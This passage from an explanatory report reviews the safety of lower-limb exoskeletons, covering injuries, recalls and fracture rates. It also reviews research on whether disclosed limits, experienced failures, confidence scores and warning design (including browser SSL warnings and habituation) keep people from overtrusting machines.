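The permitted uses also depend on the wearer. People with higher spinal injuries (T4 to T6) may use the ReWalk 7 only in rehabilitation institutions. The Eve is open to adults with a spinal cord injury at any level, but Wandercraft's *A new way to move* rules out wet ground, crowds and parking lots, and warns users never to cross a public street because the device is too slow. Users and their companions learn these limits in five two-hour training sessions, according to Wandercraft's (2026) announcement of the clearance.

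None of these three devices is for children. Lifeward's *ReWalk Important Safety Information* sets a minimum age of 18 and excludes people with cerebral palsy, which can cause a movement disability in childhood. Exoskeletons designed for children work differently. *Physiotherapy-assisted overground exoskeleton use* (Bradley, Januario de Holanda and colleagues, 2024) describes the Trexo Plus, which powers a child's legs inside a wheeled walking frame. In *Evaluating the rehabilitative and assistive impact of the Agilik exoskeleton*, Nossa, Malerba and colleagues (2026) tested a knee exoskeleton with eight children on level ground and on slopes.

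These devices still fall well short of what the parents hoped for in 2017. When Borenstein and colleagues asked where they would like their child to use an exoskeleton in future, 77 of the 97 chose school and 57 chose outdoor settings. A school has crowds, stairs and wet floors, all of which adults using the newest home exoskeleton must avoid.

### Recorded injuries and malfunctions

Parents worried mostly about falls, but recorded injuries are more often to the skin. *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events* reviews studies of stationary gait robots, which stay in one place while they move the patient's legs. Between 8% and 13% of participants had an adverse event. More than half of the events affected skin or other soft tissue, often because of cuffs and straps, and only three were severe.

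The pattern is similar for wearable devices. *Clinical Application of Wearable Devices in Stroke Rehabilitation* (2026), a review of 38 studies, reports mainly redness, fatigue and passing pain. These problems were most common when patients first wore a device or began to train harder. Previnaire and colleagues cite a survey in which 60% of skin damage was attributed to poor alignment between the exoskeleton and the body.

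Falls are rare in published studies, partly because researchers take care to prevent them. *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* covers 87 studies. Only 36 gave any information about adverse effects, and one reported falls. *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury* appears to describe the same falls in more detail. Two people fell a total of three times because of programming errors in the exoskeleton, and a third fell more than ten times because of faulty crutches. Each time, they were caught by an overhead tether, which a child on a playground would not have.

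Paralysed legs lose bone density and may break under the load of walking, even without a fall. *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users* reports that one participant broke both heel bones during the first few sessions, despite careful screening. In *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis* (2024), a randomised trial, two participants had exoskeleton-related fractures when they first stood and stepped, though both may already have had undiagnosed fractures. The researchers added foot X-rays to their screening and saw no more fractures from the device.

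Estimates of the fracture rate vary. The study of wheelchair users cites 3.4% from an earlier review, and Lifeward puts the rate at under 4% of ReWalk users. More recent company data, which BriefGlance summarised in 2026, show a fall from 3% to 0.3% between 2020 and 2025. Better patient selection or incomplete reporting could explain the fall.

The FDA's *TPLC* database is another source, though a small one, with 17 reports about powered exoskeletons from 2021 to 2025, 12 of them from the last two years. Fractures were the most common injury. Seven reports identified no problem with the device or its use, and four gave too little information to tell. The others included two fires, two battery problems, a device that tipped over and one case of wrong settings. The database does not show how many people used exoskeletons, so nobody can calculate a rate from it or tell whether the devices became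 more dangerous.

Makers have also recalled exoskeletons or changed their instructions after finding a hazard:

- In 2017 ReWalk's maker began a recall after complaints of injuries to the bones of the lower leg, according to a database compiled by ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists.
- In 2020 the company wrote to users after two reports that a battery pack had caught fire while charging. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall ReWalk* (2021) gives the cause as the device's design.
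- In April 2025 Wandercraft warned that the Atalante X could lose its balance sideways and let the patient fall. It told operators to keep at least one hand on the handles throughout each session. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Atalante X* (2025) gives the cause as use error.

The Atalante X case may involve overtrust, since an operator could easily assume that a self-balancing machine does not need to be held steady, but the record does not include what the operators believed. It is also unclear whether overtrust contributed to the three stair accidents that ReWalk's maker recorded in Europe between 2015 and May 2022. The company attributed them to choosing the wrong mode, ignoring the instructions and a handrail that was too short at the top step. A user might ignore instructions because of overtrust, haste or forgetfulness.

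Companies have not always collected the data that could settle such questions. In 2016 the FDA warned ReWalk's maker for not doing the safety studies required after the device went on sale (Brennan, 2016, *FDA Warns Wearable Exoskeleton Manufacturer Over Post-Market Surveillance Failures*). Later studies are more reassuring, but they involve selected patients under close supervision. Previnaire and colleagues, whose study Wandercraft sponsored, found one minor adverse event among 33 patients in 546 sessions.

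Refusing an exoskeleton also has risks. In *Randomized, crossover clinical trial on the safety, feasibility, and usability* (2025), participants walked in both a powered exoskeleton called the ABLE and unpowered leg braces. Over 100 sessions with each, the researchers recorded 17 adverse events with the exoskeleton and 31 with the braces, mostly pain and skin damage. The devices did not cause all of these events, but a patient who chose the braces for safety might well have been wrong.

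## Does it help to tell people a machine's limits, or must they see it fail?

Makers of exoskeletons tell users what the devices cannot do, in manuals and training sessions. Experiments with other machines suggest that this is often not enough, because people can hear about a limit and still expect the machine to work in situations where that limit applies. People who have experienced a machine's failure themselves check it more carefully and catch more of its later failures, but mainly the kinds they have already seen. The experience can also make them trust the machine less than its reliability justifies.

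### Stating accuracy and limits

A statement of limits is text or speech about what a machine cannot do or how often it makes mistakes. Users may get it before or while using the machine. The simplest kind is an accuracy rate, such as "this system is right nine times in ten".

Telling people how accurate a system is doesn't always make them more careful. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites experiments in which this information made people rely on the system more, which may be reasonable if the system is good. In studies of large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, expressions of uncertainty made people rely on the models less.

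What people observe often outweighs what they hear. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, cite controlled studies in which a system's observed accuracy often influenced trust and reliance more than its stated accuracy did. (XAI stands for explainable AI.)

Their own experiment tested whether lay users judge an AI system better once they know its weaknesses. In October 2025, 418 people in the UK looked at the system's predictions for 15 images of skin lesions. Each prediction came with the estimated likelihood of melanoma, a map of the areas that had influenced the result, and a reliability score. The reliability score was low when the image was unlike those the system had learned from. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was. The 10% who estimated accuracy best earned a small bonus.

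Before they started, the participants got one of five introductions. The table shows how much each group went on to trust the predictions.

| Introduction | Average trust (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| No examples | 0.67 |
| Two confident predictions | 0.70 |
| Two unconfident predictions | 0.71 |
| One of each | 0.71 |
| One of each, plus a demonstration of a weakness | 0.73 |

The weakness was that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same. People who knew this trusted the predictions more than people who had seen no examples. Trust in the other groups did not differ from trust in either of these two by enough to rule out chance.

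There is little evidence that the disclosure itself caused the increase, because the group that saw the weakness also saw two examples and did not differ significantly from the group that saw only the examples. People may simply trust a system more when they know more about it. The increase also wasn't clearly overtrust, because average trust in every group was close to the accuracy of the predictions people had seen.

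Ventura and colleagues recorded only what participants said and never had them accept or reject a diagnosis, so the experiment cannot show whether disclosing limits changes behaviour. The ratings are also hard to interpret, because participants gave nearly the same answers to questions about trust, trustworthiness and accuracy. On a general questionnaire about the system, the differences between the groups disappeared once the researchers controlled for factors such as participants' prior trust in AI.

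The researchers conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust and the system's performance, and the introduction explained about another 3%. Some of this difference probably arose because the system did better on some sets than on others, so the gap would have varied even if everyone had given the same trust rating. For the trust ratings themselves, the cases explained 6% of the variation and the introduction 5%.

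The researchers found no sign that practice over the 15 cases made people's trust better calibrated, though the statistical models they tried for this question were unreliable. Participants never found out which lesions were really melanomas, so they had little to learn from.

### Showing confidence

A machine's stated accuracy describes its overall performance. A confidence score applies to a single answer, so it could help people judge how much to trust that answer. This only works if the machine is right more often when the score is high.

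Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, tested confidence scores in two trivia tournaments, where 23 experienced players worked in teams with 16 AI systems. For some questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. One team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, and correctly chose nitrogen. It then saw that one system had answered carbon with 93% confidence and the other nitrogen with 87%. The team kept its answer.

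The AI's confidence scores were often this unhelpful. When the players and the AI disagreed, using the scores to decide who was right worked about as well as chance. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the result may not apply to current models.

Even with an accurate score, users have to decide whether to accept the system's answer. Ventura and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal that people should weigh the AI's chance of being right against their own. If a system is 70% sure of an answer, an expert who is right 90% of the time on such questions should usually keep her own answer, but a novice who is right half the time would do better to take the system's.

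### Explaining single answers

Many AI systems explain their answers, partly so users can judge when to trust them. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this work to a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched in 2016 with user trust as its central aim. The paper argues that it has largely failed. Many explanations come from a second, simpler model that only approximates the system, so they may not describe how it reached its answer. The paper also cites a review of 34 systems published between 2019 and 2021, in which most explanations were shallow. Interactive explanations helped people most but were the least used.

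Afroogh and colleagues would rather have qualified experts test whether a system's answers are correct. Their position paper criticises explanations added to opaque systems after the fact, not every attempt to make AI understandable.

Explanations can increase people's reliance on AI without helping them spot its mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed correct advice 69.9% of the time without an explanation and 74.6% with one. When the advice was wrong, they corrected it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

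Explanations like these can still improve results. If the AI were right in 80 of 100 cases, people would accept nearly four more correct answers, while the number of wrong answers they correct would fall by at most about half an answer. That is a good trade when all errors are equally serious, but it could be a bad one for a machine whose rare errors cause falls.

People seem to take a good explanation as a sign that the machine is competent. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations made participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper suggests that people struggle to tell whether they have understood an explanation or merely read a fluent one, and language models can explain wrong answers fluently too. The trivia players made a related mistake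 when they were swayed by quotations and by explanations that resembled the question, although coherent reasoning was a better sign of a right answer.

Other studies found that explanations did help. Players in the trivia tournaments abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the explanation cited specific clues from the question. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites a study in which people judged their own abilities more accurately and made better decisions about what to delegate when explanations showed how the AI's reasoning differed from theirs.

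The useful explanations seem to give people something to check. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into those that get users to consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the AI and its reliability. An explanation that points to a clue does some of both. For example, if an exoskeleton's display read "left foot not flat", the wearer could look down and check, but she could do much less with "step unsafe, 92% confidence".

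### Drivers who knew the limits and still crashed

An experiment on a Swedish test track shows most clearly that people can know a machine's limits and still fail to act on them. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a car that appeared to drive itself. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed the behaviour of 76 of the drivers in more detail.

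Sixteen of these drivers read instructions about the system's limits, and the other 60 attended classroom training. All of them learned that they had to watch the road and intervene when necessary, such as when there was an object in the lane. If they looked away too much, they got a reminder.

For half an hour the car followed another without trouble. Then the car in front changed lanes, revealing a rubbish bag or a stationary inflatable car about three seconds ahead. The drivers could have glimpsed the object earlier, from the top of a rise. Their own car gave no warning and did not brake, and 21 of the 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it.

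Afterwards, 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the object, although they had been told otherwise. A third of them never touched the wheel and about half never steered. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel didn't seem to help, since 9 of the 30 who had to do so crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who didn't have to.

Trust made a much bigger difference. Of the 46 drivers who said they had trusted the car to handle the situation, 21 crashed. None of the 26 who reported low trust did. Drivers with low trust typically began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.1 seconds for those with high trust.

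Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that the brain constantly predicts what will happen next and that people act when that prediction is wrong. A driver who expects the car to brake will let an object get closer before reacting. If so, the drivers may have remembered the rule but not used it to predict what the car would do. Half an hour of watching the car drive faultlessly may also have taught them the opposite of what they had learned in the classroom.

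The experiment has limits of its own:

- All 76 drivers received instructions, so we can't tell whether more would have crashed without them.
- The drivers reported their trust after the event, and those who had just crashed may have remembered it differently.
- The track had no other traffic, and hitting a bag or an inflatable car is not very frightening.

People sometimes know what to do but have too little time to do it. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator in which the car suddenly braked for no reason. Drivers could override this by pressing the accelerator, but 25 of 32 failed to. Half of the 32 had received the kind of information that car manuals give, so at least nine informed drivers failed, and they may have needed practice more than information.

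### Training with real failures

Experiments on a simulated spacecraft have compared telling people about failures with letting them experience some. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports one in which 24 engineering students were trained to look after the spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The students could check the aid by looking up tank levels, flow rates and other readings.

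The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid worked perfectly throughout training. For the others, it missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them after each session how well they had detected faults. In the later test, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. The table shows how many students failed to notice when the aid missed a fault.

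| | Only heard that the aid could fail | Also experienced missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| First missed fault in the test | 80% | 18% |
| Second missed fault in the test | 22% | 18% |

Students who had experienced missed faults also looked up more information while everything seemed normal, about 19 items a minute compared with 14. The other group had nearly caught up by the second missed fault, which suggests that they learned from one real failure what they had not learned from the instructions. With an exoskeleton, the first failure could make the user fall.

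The training did not carry over to a different kind of failure. At the end of the test, the aid raised the alarm correctly but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper also found that training did not carry over. People who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid raised no alarm.

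It can be sensible to judge an aid's alarm and its diagnosis separately, because an aid with a poor alarm may still diagnose faults well. But if people do this, training has to include a failure of each important function. By the same logic, someone who has practised recovering when an exoskeleton misses a step may be no better prepared for a flat battery.

The exact percentages are uncertain because the analysis included only 23 students, after one was excluded for not following the procedure. A larger experiment from the same laboratory supports the main finding. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave 88 engineering students a similar task and warned all of them to check the aid's diagnoses. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared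 with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before.

In this experiment, some of the students worked with the aid for two hours, and those who had seen it fail at the start checked more of the relevant readings throughout, 97% compared with 92%. Neither experiment tested people days or weeks later, when many patients would be using an exoskeleton at home.

Five of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis did so even though they had checked every reading needed to reject it. Four seem to have looked at the readings without really taking them in, and the fifth noticed the contradiction but followed the aid anyway. Experiencing the aid's failures made errors less common but did not eliminate them, which fits the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias.

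### Watching failures and getting feedback

Watching a machine fail on video seems to have a weaker effect. Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 people to imagine going on a four-week safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Before leaving, some watched a video of the robot working and others watched it fail. Each day of the safari, participants chose between an enjoyable trip and a dull drive to a place where they could check on the robot.

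The failure video initially lowered trust to 3.5 out of 10, compared with 6.5 for those who saw the robot succeed. After a week in which the robot worked every day, trust was 6.8 in the group that saw it fail and 7.6 in the group that saw it succeed. The video had no detectable effect on how often people checked on the robot. Bad customer reviews lowered initial trust only slightly, and that effect disappeared within a week.

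The students on the spacecraft had to handle failures themselves and got feedback from an experimenter, which may explain why their training worked better. The safari was also imaginary, so checking may have felt less important. Still, a family that watches a video of an exoskeleton falling over may forget the lesson after a few good weeks at home.

People can also learn from feedback after each decision, as they did in Jones and colleagues' chatbot experiments. The trivia teams, who could see which AI answers had been right, reduced their own error rate from 28% to 18% as they played. The tournaments had no comparison group without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice at the game or from choosing better AI teammates.

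### Failing on purpose

Bahner and colleagues cite experiments, including 1993 work by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, as evidence that people become complacent when a machine's reliability is high and constant. Borenstein, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Pediatric Robotics and Ethics*, cite the same 1993 work for the idea that occasional mistakes can keep users vigilant. They suggest that a healthcare robot may sometimes need to fail deliberately, because warnings are unlikely to prevent overtrust completely.

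Borenstein and colleagues give the example of a child in an exoskeleton who wants to climb a ladder. If the exoskeleton fails before the climb, the child may only be frustrated, but if it fails halfway up, injury is almost certain. They therefore want to better understand how deliberate failure affects overall safety before anyone designs it into a robot.

In the safer version, the exoskeleton could refuse to start the climb and tell the child why, without actually failing. That would protect her on this ladder whether or not she learned anything from it, and no one would have to deceive her about what the device can do.

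A staged malfunction on level ground is harder to justify. Even a small stumble could injure someone with fragile bones. The spacecraft experiments also suggest that a stumble would mainly make the wearer watch for more stumbles and might do little to prepare her for a ladder. If families discovered that some faults were deliberate, they might start to dismiss real ones.

A therapist could instead demonstrate failures in the clinic while an overhead harness holds the patient. This would be closer to the training that worked in the spacecraft experiments, because the patient would know that failures were part of the lesson and have to respond to them. This approach still needs testing with exoskeletons, since those experiments involved engineering students reading a screen.

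### When people end up trusting too little

Seeing a machine fail can reduce trust sharply. In the fourth week of the imaginary safari, the feeding robot failed on three days in a row, and average trust fell from 7.8 to 3.4. It fell furthest, to 3.0, among people who had read enthusiastic reviews beforehand, compared with 3.9 among those who had read bad ones. Overselling a machine may therefore lead to undertrust once it fails. But 3.4 isn't obviously too low for a robot that worked on 25 of 28 days, because a cat that misses three days of meals dies.

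In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, an early failure also caused a sharp drop in trust. Trust recovered slowly as the aid gave correct diagnoses, but never reached the level of the group that had not seen a failure. The lower trust did little apparent harm, since the students kept using the aid and their extra checks did not measurably slow them down. They trusted the aid less but were also less likely to follow it when it was wrong, which is roughly what the training was meant to achieve.

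The trivia teams had more to lose by giving up on a machine, because muting an AI teammate stopped it from answering on its own for the rest of the game. One team muted an AI after it answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ. Eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have without muting. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily and lost points its AI teammates would have won.

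Teams usually muted the AI too late, but the 18% of decisions that came too early were further off, by nearly ten questions in a game of twenty. On questions where teams could see the AI's answer before deciding, they also missed correct answers more often (3.9% of opportunities) than they followed wrong ones (1.7%). The players were experts, so they had good reason to trust their own judgment.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. Telling such people about the machine's limits might only confirm their high opinion of themselves, and they may need feedback on their own mistakes as well as the machine's.

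Researchers disagree about whether distrust spreads from one part of a machine to another. Muir and Moray found in 1996 that it did, but the students Bahner and colleagues studied became warier only of the function that had failed. If patients respond as those students did, a therapist could show them an exoskeleton failing on a slope without discouraging them from using it on a level floor.

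## What makes a person notice, understand and obey a warning?

An exoskeleton wearer who learned the device's limits in training may not think of them when she reaches a wet floor. A warning, meaning any message about a hazard, can remind her. It helps only if she notices, understands and follows it. Researchers call this last step compliance. In experiments, compliance has risen most when the safe action took little effort or stood out as the recommended choice. Better wording has helped less consistently.

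### From the label to the action

The psychologist Michael Wogalter and his colleagues divide the warning process into stages in their communication-human information processing model. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes how a warning travels from a source through a channel to a receiver, who then has to pay attention to it, understand it, believe it and feel motivated enough to act.

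An exoskeleton might carry a label that reads "Do not use on wet ground", a limit Wandercraft sets for its Eve. The source of this warning is the maker, and a wearer who thinks the company only wants to avoid lawsuits may dismiss it, though she would listen to the same advice from her physiotherapist.

The channel is the printed label. If the label is on the back of the hip frame, she can't see it while wearing the device. Putting the warning in the manual may be no better. Smith (2010), in *On-product Warnings as Reminders*, cites a survey of 365 people in which only 59% said they had read the manual of the car they drove most often. Those who said they had read it estimated they had read about half.

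People may not notice a warning label even when it is in plain view. In a 1977 experiment by Dorris and Purswell, none of the 100 students who used hammers with warning labels noticed the labels. Wogalter and colleagues recommend large bold print, strong contrast, colour, borders and symbols. Lab Manager, a trade publication, reports a study in which redesigned laboratory signs improved response time by more than 50%, although a faster response is not necessarily a safer one.

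She may then misunderstand the label. She could take "wet ground" to mean rain outdoors, not a freshly mopped corridor or a bathroom floor. The label also gives no reason for the rule, so she might assume that water damages the motors and a few quick steps across the tiles are harmless.

Even if she fully understands the warning, she may not obey it if she believes she won't slip, perhaps because she has already crossed a damp kitchen twice without slipping. The drivers on the Swedish test track made a similar mistake when they expected the car to avoid an object, although they had learned that it might not.

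A person who believes a warning may still lack the motivation to obey it. Someone may accept that a wet floor is dangerous but cross it anyway because she needs the toilet on the other side and nobody is around to dry the tiles.

Finally, she may decide to obey but be unable to. If she notices the water only when she is standing in it, she has to turn round or step backwards, and she may never have practised either. Wogalter and colleagues advise training people whenever a warning calls for an immediate or complicated response, because people cannot learn such a response from a short message.

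### Why fairly good is not good enough

A warning can fail at any of these seven stages, so small losses add up. If 90% of the wearers who reach each stage get past it, about 48% (0.9⁷) would stay off the wet floor. For 90% of wearers to comply, about 98.5% of those who reach each stage would have to get past it.

These figures are invented, but they show why designers should look for the weakest stage. If only half of the wearers are motivated enough to comply and the other stages stay at 90%, compliance falls to 27%. A new label that everyone notices would raise compliance to only 30%, while raising motivation to 90% would bring it back to 48%.

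In *The influence of position, highlighting, and imbedding on warning effectiveness*, a master's thesis that tested product warnings, fewer people read the warning than noticed it, and even fewer complied with it. People complied less often when other text surrounded the key warning.

The stages do not always come in order, however. Smith cites research in which whether people would read a product's warning depended mainly on how dangerous they thought the product was. A wearer who already believes her exoskeleton is safe may therefore never look for a label, and so never notice the warning. Smith also suggests that a label can remind people of a hazard without their consciously noticing the label.

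### Effort and example

McKenna (1988), in *Warning compliance*, gave people a chemistry task with a warning to wear a mask and gloves. Fewer people complied when it took more effort. The table shows compliance rates from the chemistry experiments that McKenna published with Wogalter and Allison, and from two field studies by Dingus, Hathaway and Hunn (1991).

| Task and protection | Easy to comply | Hard to comply |
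|---|---|---|
| Chemistry task: mask and gloves | 73% | 17% |
| Trying a cleaning product: rubber gloves | about 88% | 25% |
| Playing racquetball: protective eyewear | 60% | 0% |

Effort may not explain all of these differences. Some people in the "hard" groups had no equipment on site, so they may have been willing to comply but unable to. In later work on the cleaning product, people thought it was more dangerous when gloves came in the package, so the gloves may have worked partly as a warning.

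The exoskeleton wearer might find it easier to obey the warning if a wheelchair were parked on the dry side of the bathroom door or a companion were close enough to call. Either could improve compliance more than larger print on the label.

People also copy one another. McKenna found that participants were more likely to wear the mask and gloves if one other person wore them, and less likely if that person did not, whether compliance was easy or hard. *Extending Knowledge of the Effects of Social Influence in Warning Compliance* (2000) reports the same result with protective equipment, and that a group has this influence even if only a majority of its members agree. A patient who sees others cross a wet clinic entrance in their exoskeletons may well follow them, even if the label on hers forbids it.

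### Wording

Wogalter and colleagues recommend that a warning have four parts: a signal word such as "danger" or "caution", the hazard, the consequences and what to do. "Do not use on wet ground" has only the last of these. A fuller version might read:

"WARNING. The feet of this device can slip on wet floors, and it cannot stop a fall. You could break your leg. Stop before the wet area and call your companion."

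The US standard for safety labels reserves "danger" for imminent hazards that will kill or seriously injure anyone who doesn't avoid them. "Warning" is for hazards that could do so, and "caution" is for lesser injuries. In the research that Wogalter and colleagues review, people usually took "danger" to be the most serious, but the difference between "warning" and "caution" was less clear. In *Safety Signs & Labels*, Young, Frantz and colleagues (2002) doubt that following the standard makes people more likely to obey a label.

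Better evidence supports being specific. Wogalter and colleagues report that explicit warnings, such as "Severe lung injury can result" rather than "You could be injured", made people see more danger, intend to be more careful and use more protective equipment. Smith tested specific wording on people installing computer memory, which static electricity can damage. More of them took the precautions when the product label was explicit than when it was general, whether or not they had also seen the manual.

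Specific warnings tend to be longer, though, and people may not read a long one. Wogalter and colleagues suggest leaving out whatever the rest of the warning makes obvious. They also recommend bullet points instead of paragraphs, and cite an experiment in which more people complied with a warning when it included their name. An exoskeleton with a screen could easily show the wearer's name.

### Placement, timing and a second signal

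Warnings work best when they appear close to the hazard in space and time. Wogalter and colleagues cite an experiment in which 98% of participants noticed a warning attached to the filing cabinet they were working with. According to Smith, a 1995 experiment found that people complied more often with a warning on the product than with one on the box or in the manual, and that only the warning on the product reached the more expert users.

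A warning's placement can matter more than its size. In a chemistry experiment by Magurno and Wogalter (1994), more people complied with a warning among the task instructions than with one on a posted sign, although the sign was over 40 times larger. People also complied less when they worked under time pressure while someone judged them. A wearer hurrying to the bathroom in front of her family is under similar pressure.

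A warning near a hazard can help even people who already know about the hazard. In Smith's experiment, compliance rose when people had longer to read the manual and when the product carried a standard label, and the two effects added together. The wearer sees the label on the exoskeleton's frame when she puts the device on, but she may not reach the wet bathroom floor until an hour later, so a sign on the bathroom door would be better timed.

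People may notice a warning at the right moment and still not change what they do. Gill, Barbera and Precht (1993) tested three labels for a portable electric heater, including one that people had to handle before they could use the heater. That label attracted the most attention, but none of the three made people use the heater safely.

Warnings can also engage two senses at once, for instance with a sound that directs people to a written message. Wogalter and colleagues cite an experiment in which a spoken warning produced a "strong and reliable increase in compliance". Speech may have an advantage over beeps, because people have to learn what a beep means. A second signal also helps people who cannot see or hear the first. But sounds soon annoy people, especially if many of them are false alarms.

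### What browser warnings show about design

Researchers have used web browsers to study warnings on a much larger scale. When a browser cannot confirm that a connection to a website is private, it interrupts the user with an SSL warning. The user can then leave or continue to the site.

People heed many browser warnings, but compliance varies with the browser and the kind of warning. In 2013 field data covering more than 25 million warnings, Firefox users heeded nearly 70% of SSL warnings and Chrome users only 30%, according to *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015). In the same data, people heeded between 77% and 93% of warnings about malicious or fake websites, depending on the browser and the threat.

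According to an earlier experiment, the design of the warnings explains a third to half of the difference in how often Chrome and Firefox users comply with SSL warnings, though the two browsers may also attract different users. When Google briefly showed a version of Firefox's warning in Chrome, compliance rose to 44%.

Felt and colleagues then redesigned Chrome's warning. They replaced a technical paragraph about security certificates with the heading "Your connection is not private" and one sentence about what attackers might steal. To make leaving the site the obvious choice, they put that option on a bright blue button, while users who wanted to continue first had to click a plain "Advanced" link. They call this opinionated design. They tested the changes on people using early versions of Chrome, with more than 4,000 warnings in each group.

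| Text | Design | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new, simpler text alone raised compliance by 1.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Adding the new design raised it by another 26 points. Nobody saw the new design with the old text, so it is unclear whether the design would have worked as well without the simpler wording.

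Google chose the grey version for the public release of Chrome. Compliance among ordinary users rose from 37% to 62%, based on more than 20 million warnings before the change and another 20 million after it.

People's understanding improved much less. In a separate survey, Felt and colleagues showed people either the old or the new text and asked what might happen if they ignored the warning while checking their email. The choices were that their computer might get malware or that a hacker might read their email. The share who correctly chose the hacker rose from 38% with the old text to 49% with the new, which is about what guessing would produce.

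So the redesign changed what people did but taught them little about the threat. That may be enough when the safe action is always the same. But a wearer who avoids wet floors without knowing that the danger is slipping may walk confidently onto a polished or icy floor.

Higher compliance isn't always better. Badly configured websites often trigger SSL warnings when there is no attack, and Felt and colleagues could not tell which warnings signaled real attacks. Some users may have left because they could not find the link to continue. The researchers saw no complaints about this, but they had no direct way to count people who gave up or switched browsers.

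### Habituation

People may also have obeyed Chrome's new warning because it was new. Felt and colleagues think novelty was not the only reason, since compliance was still 61% several months later. But most Chrome users saw an SSL warning no more than once a month, so this result may not apply to the exoskeleton wearer, who sees her label every time she puts the device on.

Habituation, the weakening of a person's response to a repeated signal, can begin almost at once. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. It fell less with polymorphic warnings, whose appearance changes.

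*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), by some of the same researchers, extended this work to five consecutive days. The researchers scanned 15 people and tracked their eye movements. Each day the participants saw 20 warnings that always looked the same and 20 that varied, for example by turning red, gaining a symbol or jiggling. Every warning appeared four times a day.

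Attention declined during each day and only partly recovered overnight, so it also fell over the week. People also lost interest in the varying warnings, though more slowly.

Lying in a scanner and looking at 260 images a day is unlike ordinary computer use, and the participants did not have to obey the warnings. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 102 students used their own Android phones for three weeks. Every weekday the students chose, installed and ranked three apps from an online store. They saw about five warnings a day, each listing what an app would be allowed to do.

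Researchers told students to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them through the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. The students passed a quiz on these rules and knew they might lose course credit for breaking them too often. One group always saw the same style of warning, while the other saw 16 styles in rotation, half of them animated.

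| Warning's appearance | Risky apps rejected at the start | Risky apps rejected after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Varying | 87% | 76% |

Because the students had passed the quiz, the decline probably wasn't due to misunderstanding. Habituation is one possible cause. Another is that the apps were actually safe, so students who broke the rules came to no harm and may have concluded that the warnings didn't matter. The wearer could conclude the same after crossing a damp kitchen without slipping. But the apps were safe for both groups, so the difference between the groups is good evidence that varying a warning's appearance helps.

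Students in the better group still accepted about a quarter of the risky apps by the end. Three weeks is short compared with the months or years someone might use an exoskeleton at home.

Changing a warning's content may not help if people have stopped looking at it. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which people repeatedly dismissed a message on a screen. When the researchers changed its content, only 14% of participants noticed immediately.

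Familiarity with a type of product can make people pay less attention even to warnings they have never seen. Wogalter and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to notice a warning when they first use a product than when they switch to a similar one. An experienced exoskeleton wearer who gets a new model may therefore overlook the limits that differ from those of her old one.

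An exoskeleton with a screen could vary its warnings as the app store did, although animation might distract someone who is concentrating on her steps. A printed label is harder to change, but a therapist could replace it with a different design at each check-up. Warning less often may also help. Attention partly recovers when people have a break from a warning, so a reminder only on rainy days would probably stay effective longer than one every time the device starts.

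### Children, older people and people with cognitive impairment

Many of these experiments used university students, who generally read well and have good memories. A warning that works for them may fail with rehabilitation patients, so Wogalter and colleagues recommend testing warnings on the people who will use the product.

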